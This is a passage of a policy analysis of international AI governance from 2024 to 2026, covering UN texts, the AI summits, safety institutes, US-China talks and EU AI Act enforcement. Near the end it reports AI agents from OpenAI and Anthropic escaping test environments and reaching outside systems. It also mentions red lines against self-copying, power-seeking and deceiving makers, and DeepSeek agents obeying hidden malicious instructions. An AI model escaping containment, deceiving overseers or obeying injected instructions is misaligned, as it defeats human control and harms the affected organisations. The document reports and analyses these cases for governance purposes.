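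These conditions are hard to apply. The members did not say how to measure them, and they left the decision to governments, with the scientific panel keeping a "watching brief". They also warned that because the technology is so fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge may leave the response too late. Yet two of their three conditions describe a threat that has already emerged. Only the first leaves time to act, and governments would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty before inspections could begin.

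### Two resolutions, one American and one Chinese

Before the report appeared, the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States introduced the first on 21 March 2024 and China the second on 1 July.

The UN General Assembly's American-led resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is about AI for sustainable development and treats safety as a condition of getting the benefits. It encourages states, "where appropriate", to promote testing of AI systems before use, channels for outsiders to report faults and incidents, and better physical security for the systems. The Assembly uses firmer language on human rights and "calls upon" states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. In a long passage, it asks richer countries to help poorer ones with money, skills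 and technology. The technology is to be shared "on mutually agreed terms", so no state or company has to hand it over.

The Chinese-led resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), aims mainly to raise the technological capabilities of developing countries, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The resolution emphasises that states should have "equal opportunities" in designing and developing AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, argued that most people had not yet had real access to the technology, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). On safety, the Chinese drafters adopted the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and most of its definition.

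Neither resolution contains a capability threshold or sets up a system for testing models or reporting incidents. The American text mentions accidents and malicious actors, but not biological weapons or loss of human control. Less than five months before that text passed, both governments had signed a warning at Bletchley that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

Both texts also exclude military AI, the American one through its definition of the systems it covers and the Chinese one explicitly. This is a large gap for frontier AI, because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. Fu told reporters that the military side was very important too. That October, 22 states, including the United States but not China, submitted a separate draft on the subject to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its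 implications* (2024).

### Why each power backed the other's text

The American and Chinese drafts initially had mostly different sponsors. The American draft started with 55 states, including 19 of the EU's 27 members, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. The Chinese draft started with 28, including Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan, but no EU members. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia initially sponsored both. By the time it was adopted, the American text had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to the Morning Star. The Chinese text had more than 140 by its adoption, including the United States, according to Razdan in the South China Morning Post.

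Fu called the resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as about capacity building, and he thanked Washington for its part in the negotiations. The Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024) gives a less generous explanation, that both rivals wanted to be key players in shaping AI. The two accounts are compatible. Each resolution contained something the other government wanted, since the March text already promised to close the gap between rich and poor countries and the July text repeated the American standard for safe systems. Either power would have lost support in the Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, if it had opposed help for them. Supporting that help required almost nothing of either government because neither resolution is binding.

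The limits of this cooperation were visible on the day the Chinese resolution passed. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He contrasted it with the resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The same phrase appears word for word in the American resolution of March, so both governments had endorsed it twice, but this did not stop the United States from restricting investment.

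### What the Global Digital Compact kept

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body published its final report. Diplomats had been negotiating the compact since April, with the body's interim report available to them. In some cases they had settled on a weaker version of a proposal before the final report was published, so differences between the two documents do not necessarily mean that negotiators removed something.

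| Advisory report | Global Digital Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Kept, with the details left to the General Assembly |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Kept, with no fixed frequency |
| Voluntary sharing of serious incidents | Absent |
| Standards exchange | An appeal to standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity network and global fund | Support for capacity building, and a request for options on voluntary financing |
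| Data framework | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | The prospect of a UN office for digital technology in general |
| Conditions for reconsidering an agency | Absent |

The Compact thus kept the panel and the dialogue, through which governments learn and talk, and turned most of the report's other proposals into requests for further work. States needed another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would operate, and the funding took longer. A year after the Compact, Guterres said in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* that he had submitted the financing options and would soon begin consultations on a fund. He announced the fund only in July 2026, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

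In the same speech, Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". The agreement was universal, but measured by the five degrees, it covered only shared science and a place to discuss everything else. The loss of incident sharing matters most for frontier AI, because it was the only proposal under which governments would have told one another about dangerous events as they happened.

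### Inclusion first, frontier risk later

A government worried mainly about frontier models gained little from this programme. Three of the report's seven recommendations concern access to skills, money and data, and the advisory body's members wrote that they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks. They mentioned extinction as a fear they had heard in consultations, and said they did not know whether a good or a bad future was more likely. To such a government, the UN spent the year on who should take part in discussions while the companies it was meant to help govern kept training larger models.

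The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI commissioned a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries. Of these, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to reliable information, and 75 per cent about states using AI in war. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. The question covered only the next 18 months, so the answers are a poor guide to dangers that people expect later. On a scale of one to five, experts from outside the Western group rated their concern about unintended autonomous actions at 3.28, against 2.95 for those inside it, which contradicts the idea that loss of control is a preoccupation of rich countries. A UN process could have given that risk more attention without losing the countries it was trying to include.

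The members answered the wider objection by arguing that universal consent has to come first. Any red lines that states draw for AI, they said, "will only be enforceable if there is global buy-in" and monitoring. Small groups also risk defeating their own purpose if they leave out countries where incidents may start or rules may be looser. A fund and a training network give those countries a reason to join, much as the IAEA offered help with nuclear power in return for inspections. Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members' work, welcomed the process in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) as a possible opening for the UN to lead coordination in a fragmented field.

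Universal participation matters more for some rules than for others. A lasting ban on a type of system needs nearly every country, because developers can move and published weights cross borders. A first agreement to report serious incidents could start with fewer, since in 2024 the United States and China could have covered most frontier developers between them. The advisory body observed that any given AI system becomes cheaper over time while the most advanced ones become more expensive. If so, a few states can control what happens at the frontier for a while, but they need everyone else's consent once the same abilities become cheap enough to spread.

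## Summits, safety institutes and talks with China, May 2024 to February 2026

While diplomats in New York worked on bodies for all 193 UN members, the governments that had met at Bletchley kept holding their own summits. South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The signatories and the attention given to severe risks from frontier models changed each time.

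| Text | China | EU or Commission | United States | Britain | Severe risks from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, by leaders (May 2024) | Not invited | Backed | Backed | Backed | Support for safety institutes and company commitments |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Took part, did not sign | Backed | Backed | Backed | Weapons and loss of control named, thresholds promised |
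| Paris statement (February 2025) | Backed | Backed | Declined | Declined | Not mentioned |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Backed | Backed | Backed | Backed | General language on secure and trustworthy AI |

### Seoul: ministers promise to define severe risk

The leaders met online on 21 May. As at Bletchley, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The UN and the Commission sent representatives to that meeting too, the Philippine News Agency reported in *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. Guterres complained in his message to the summit that companies were still deploying AI with little oversight or accountability, according to China Daily.

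The ministers produced the most specific text on frontier risk in the series. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces it with the leaders' texts. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals before the summit in France.

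Shared thresholds would have moved the summits from shared science to common tests and standards. But the ministers described the thresholds only as an ambition and did not say what a developer or government would have to do once a model crossed one.

Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined the discussion of safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But China is not on the list of signatories, and the British government gave no reason. Beijing may have disliked the plan for safety institutes to share test data, since it had no part in their cooperation, but this is a guess. A dispute over political values is an unlikely explanation. The leaders promised to protect democratic values, but the ministers did not mention democracy, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed.

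On the opening day of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including the Beijing-based developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring severe risks before the Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce. No government had accepted such a condition for stopping. But each company would set its own risk thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for ignoring them.

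MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose downloadable models were becoming popular abroad, did not join. That year METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' published safety frameworks and found twelve, none from Chinese companies.

### Paris: China signs, the United States and Britain do not

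French officials had told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. The others were AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) confirms how far the agenda had moved. It contains no thresholds and does not mention frontier models, biological weapons or loss of human control. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. China had already signed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so the text did not have to be this mild for China to sign it.

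The Élysée listed 57 countries, including China, as signatories, along with the Commission and the UN. The UN gained the most from the text, because the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, Guterres urged them to create the panel "without delay".

When it acts abroad, the Commission has to work through the Council of the EU. Getting approval to sign the summit's statement took eleven weeks, even though the text was not binding. The Commission told the Council on 19 November 2024 that it intended to endorse the summit's statements, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. According to the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission showed drafts to national delegations three times in January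 and revised the text in response to their comments. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation then voted in favour.

At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, rejected the original purpose of the series. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, as quoted by Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry and said that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. He criticised EU internet laws and told countries that partnering with authoritarian suppliers of cheap technology would mean giving up control of their information infrastructure to them. He did not name China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, read the remark as a reference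 to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful free model the month before.

These are arguments against regulation in general. The Paris statement does not regulate anything, so they do not show which sentence in it the United States could not accept.

Britain gave different reasons. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. The complaint about security is accurate, since the statement covers only civil uses of AI and leaves out the dangers Britain had put at the centre of the Bletchley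 summit. But it is a weak reason for refusing to sign, because signing would not have stopped Britain from addressing those dangers elsewhere.

### New Delhi: everyone signs

A year later the United States, Britain, China and the EU all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. So did Russia, which had not signed at Bletchley, according to ThePrint (2026), an Indian news site. Fortune (2026) reported that the text came out late on 21 February, a day after most people had expected it. The number of endorsements, including those from international organisations, rose from 88 in early reports to 91 in later ones.

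The New Delhi declaration was easy for everyone to support. In the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the participants say that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares its benefits, and they call secure and trustworthy AI a foundation for those benefits. They made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Several voluntary schemes accompanied the text, including one to pool research capacity. Companies also made new promises, which centred on how people use AI in practice, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised to say when they would withhold a model.

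The United States signed without changing its position on governance. The day before the declaration appeared, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) also recalled with approval how Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", a shift the hosts had themselves made by 2026. Respect for national sovereignty is among the declaration's themes, according to Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also invokes sovereignty, presenting American AI exports as a way for allies to achieve it. Brookings, another Washington research institute,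 found the US endorsement noteworthy because the administration had been leaving multilateral organisations.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. If it refused then because the declaration lacked practical clarity and paid too little attention to national security, a declaration without concrete commitments should have been no easier to accept. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times. This does not prove that it followed the American lead, but it makes Downing Street's denial less convincing.

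China's signature is also weak evidence of its interest in the event. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that one participant described Chinese attendance as almost nonexistent. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, which may fully explain the low attendance.

In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres tried to bring safety back into the discussion by pointing to the UN's dialogue in Geneva that July, which he said would let countries make progress on "common safety measures".

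### The network of safety institutes

At the leaders' session in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to connect the safety institutes that several of them were creating, which was a more practical result than any of the declarations. The institutes might share information about what models can do, monitor incidents, and build tests together. The leaders wanted a network "among key partners", and China had no opportunity to become one because it was not included in their session.

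The United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent but were not separate members. The Commission's AI Office represented the EU, so a regulator worked alongside institutes that mostly relied on companies to give them access to models voluntarily.

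The network ran three joint testing exercises by the middle of 2025:

- In the first, American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a given text. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results.
- The second covered two downloadable models, from Mistral and Google, in ten languages including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English, and people still had to check the verdicts of the AI systems that graded the answers.
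- The third dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Members tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks, and concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on ranking models.

These exercises addressed the problem that governments cannot use a common threshold if two institutes obtain different scores from the same model. But the network was still learning how to measure models, and it did not decide whether any new model was safe to release. In late 2024 the British and American institutes, without the rest of the network, jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them. This was the nearest thing to the Bletchley plan for testing before release. The published reports on the second and third network exercises list the Commission among the participants but not the United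 States.

China's exclusion followed the reasoning Clifford had given for Bletchley, that the members trusted one another with sensitive tests and did not trust Beijing. China was also hard to include in practice because it had no single institute to send in 2024, and the safety association it presented in February 2025 brought together several existing organisations. Neither reason applied to all of the network's work. Testing a model anyone can download for hallucination reveals no secrets, and Chinese testers would have been useful in an exercise that included Mandarin. The network could have invited them to that exercise and kept work on weapons among close allies.

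The members then began to drop the word "safety". In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security. In June the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and protecting American companies from foreign rules that Washington considered burdensome. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the joint exercises quite accurately and made it easier for the US government to remain in the network, but it no longer implies that the members would agree on what was safe enough.

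### The International AI Safety Report

All the main governments contributed to only one product of the summits, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team published an interim version days before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

Governments influenced the International AI Safety Report through an advisory panel. Participating countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD could each nominate one expert, and 30 countries did so for the first full edition. China nominated Zeng Yi, who also served on the UN advisory body. The EU nominated Juha Heikkilä, a Commission official, and the UN's representative was Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology. The American member, Saif Khan, came from the Department of Commerce. Two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang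 Ya-Qin, were among the report's senior advisers.

The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what went in, and they made no policy recommendations. Governments did not have to approve the text line by line, as they do at the IPCC, so the writers could publish faster and neither China nor the United States could veto a finding. But a government could have an expert on the panel and still ignore the report. The Paris statement does not mention the report, although the first edition had appeared less than two weeks earlier.

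Bengio confirmed to Time magazine in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which China, the EU and the UN backed. The scientific loss was limited, because American researchers still took part and American companies still published much of the evidence. The greater loss was political, because a finding about models built in California carries less weight in Washington if the US government has not nominated anyone to review it.

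### Geneva, Lima and the scientists' dialogues

The United States and China could in principle fill some of the gaps left by the summits. On 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, their officials met in Geneva for the first government talks between the two countries devoted to AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November to hold them. The Chinese delegation, led by the diplomat Yang Tao, represented nearly every part of the Chinese state that deals with frontier AI, including the science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Cyberspace Administration.

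The talks produced no joint text. In separate statements, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Both sides described the talks as constructive. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published this point in its own account of the meeting. The presidents did not sign a joint document or define human control.

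The bilateral agreement in Lima was still a change in what China was willing to say. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that in September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on military AI, China had declined to endorse a non-binding declaration containing the same principle. That declaration covered military AI more broadly and involved nearly 100 countries. Beijing may have objected to other parts of it, or preferred to settle a nuclear question directly with the United States.

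Scientists went much further on paper. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together prominent Western and Chinese researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Zhang, who signed for themselves and not for their governments. They first met in England in October 2023 and then produced three more statements:

- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers.
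- In Venice in September 2024, they called for states to agree on how to respond to an AI emergency, for developers to prove that powerful models were safe, and for research into verification.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require evidence of safety before deployment and to set red lines that others could verify.

These proposals cover incident reporting, verification and binding limits, the three strongest of the five degrees of coordination. They do not show whether the Chinese leadership would accept an inspection. Xue Lan, one of the signatories, chaired a committee that advised the Chinese government on AI governance, so officials had easy access to the ideas. Western governments had similar access through their own signatories, but neither they nor China adopted the red lines.

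### How far China was engaged

A government is engaged, rather than just informed, if it can change a text or if it exchanges information that others could not otherwise get. By this standard, the Seoul ministers' meeting mostly informed China. Chinese officials heard the discussion of severe risks but did not sign the resulting statement. At the Geneva talks, each side heard the other's complaints. China could negotiate the texts in Paris and New Delhi, but they contained little on frontier safety worth changing.

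China had more influence on the scientific report, through Zeng's comments and the two senior advisers, and in Lima, where the aim was to get its agreement. Foreign governments received no test results from Chinese laboratories through either channel, and Chinese regulators received none from American laboratories.

Testing of Chinese models went ahead without China's involvement. In September 2025 the renamed American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The institute found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. DeepSeek would presumably want to fix this safety problem, and the Chinese government could have asked about it in a shared forum. But the evaluation came from an American agency that was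 also supposed to promote American AI, so Chinese readers had an easy reason to dismiss it.

Defenders of the restricted channels can reply that closer contact would have helped a rival learn which abilities Western governments feared most. This is persuasive for tests involving weapons, but less so for incident report formats or methods of measuring whether an agent obeys its user. By February 2026, the two most suitable places for that ordinary work each lacked one of the two leading AI powers. China was not in the testing network, and the United States had not backed the scientific report.

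## The European Commission as regulator of frontier models, 2024 to August 2026

Unlike the summit texts, the AI Act imposes obligations on developers. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits.

The Commission had not originally planned to regulate frontier models. Its first draft, of April 2021, sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or border control, and a model with many uses fit no category. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the Parliament and the member governments were still negotiating the text, and the Parliament then wanted duties for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, weeks after Bletchley, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise reached that December, the Commission enforces transparency duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and additional safety duties for providers of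 the most capable models.

### Which models count

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as models that are among the most advanced at a given time or have an equivalent impact. In 2024, only a handful of companies made them.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this category once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) to train it. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Legislators chose it because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

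A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it does not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's panel of 60 independent experts, which is separate from the UN's Scientific Panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, beginning with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, and can do so without a new law.

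### A worked example

Engineers usually estimate training computation with a simple formula:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1.8 times the threshold.

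| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 180% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but activates only a small part of them for each token, which keeps the computation low. The model was close to the frontier when it came out, yet its computation would have been far below the threshold for the presumption. The formula also leaves out later stages of training, which count towards the legal total and have used growing amounts of computation.

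If the company wants to offer the hypothetical model in the EU, it must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that it will
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based outside
- keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
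- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack

The same list applies to companies in California and in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a company from it, because the AI Act's exemptions for open models do not cover models with systemic risk.

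Enforcement would be harder against a developer in Hangzhou. A developer that gives its model away may earn little in Europe and have few assets there, and an order to withdraw the model would not affect copies people had already downloaded. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Nobody has yet tested whether this ban covers an inquiry from the AI Office.

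### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states the duties in a few lines. Independent experts explained how to fulfil them in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few that offer models with systemic risk.

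A company that follows the third chapter first writes a framework that sets out how it will judge risks and when it will act on them. For each model, it then considers four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for other dangers.

Next, the company tests the model. It should also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and may have to restrict the model or keep it off the market. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report with its evidence and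 reasoning.

The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report after a serious incident. A company has two days if its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Von der Leyen had asked for such incident reports at Bletchley, although these go to the Commission and not to an international alert system.

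Ministers in Seoul had hoped to agree on common thresholds for severe risk, but under the Code each company still defines its own risk levels. The Code goes further than the Seoul commitments in that a regulator can read a company's reasoning and dispute it.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the European Commission updates, later listed 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

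Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese provider is on the list of signatories. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, had accepted the company safety commitments from Seoul, but no regulator enforced those commitments.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the law. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, which saves them paperwork, while other companies have to convince the AI Office in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed. This is true of American companies, but much less so of the providers of downloadable models that European businesses can run themselves, since Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

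### Powers since 2 August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not penalise providers for failing to meet them. The AI Office spent that year holding technical discussions with providers, which remain its preferred method. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers, access and test their models, and require them to reduce risks. As a last resort, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A large developer might accept that as a cost of competing, so the threat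 of losing the European market probably matters more.

The staff is small for this job. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June 2026 about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety, according to Agence Europe. The research group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

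### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in late August, when it asked AI developers for information about their safety practices. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* wrongly gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had already confirmed the requests by 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

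The Commission sent two sets of questions. In one, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had received the copyright questions. Virkkunen later spoke of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, so 30 was probably the approximate total for both sets. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. She did not name the Chinese companies, and nothing is public about their answers.

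The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that companies still have a legal duty to answer them, but that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying. A request is only a preliminary step and does not mean that the company has broken the law.

### Can the Commission act on a model still in testing?

The requests came after AI agents escaped from tests that summer. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and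 sent formal requests about the incidents.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The duty to report incidents has a weakness, since the regulator depends on the company to reveal failures that outsiders may not notice.

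Lawyers disagree over whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so a company could argue that the law does not cover an unreleased model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on sale. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, also think that the current rules do not apply during development and leave Europeans unprotected.

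The Commission has given different answers about when the rules apply to a model. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. An unnamed official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took a similar position in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

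The first version has support in the text, because Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It also makes more sense as safety policy, because the Commission cannot require a secure test environment beforehand if the law applies only after an escape. But the definition on which the whole chapter depends excludes research, and no court has ruled on how the two provisions fit together. OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker claim to the exclusion than other companies, because they accepted risk management throughout a model's life when they signed the Code.

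Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was studying the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the replies had arrived on 24 November. The Commission had not announced a fine or ordered any developer to change a model.

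### Do EU rules become world rules?

In 2023, von der Leyen called the AI Act a blueprint for the whole world. The hope that other countries will follow it rests on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU rules, and if making separate products costs too much, it applies those rules everywhere. Other governments may then copy the law, partly because their own companies already comply.

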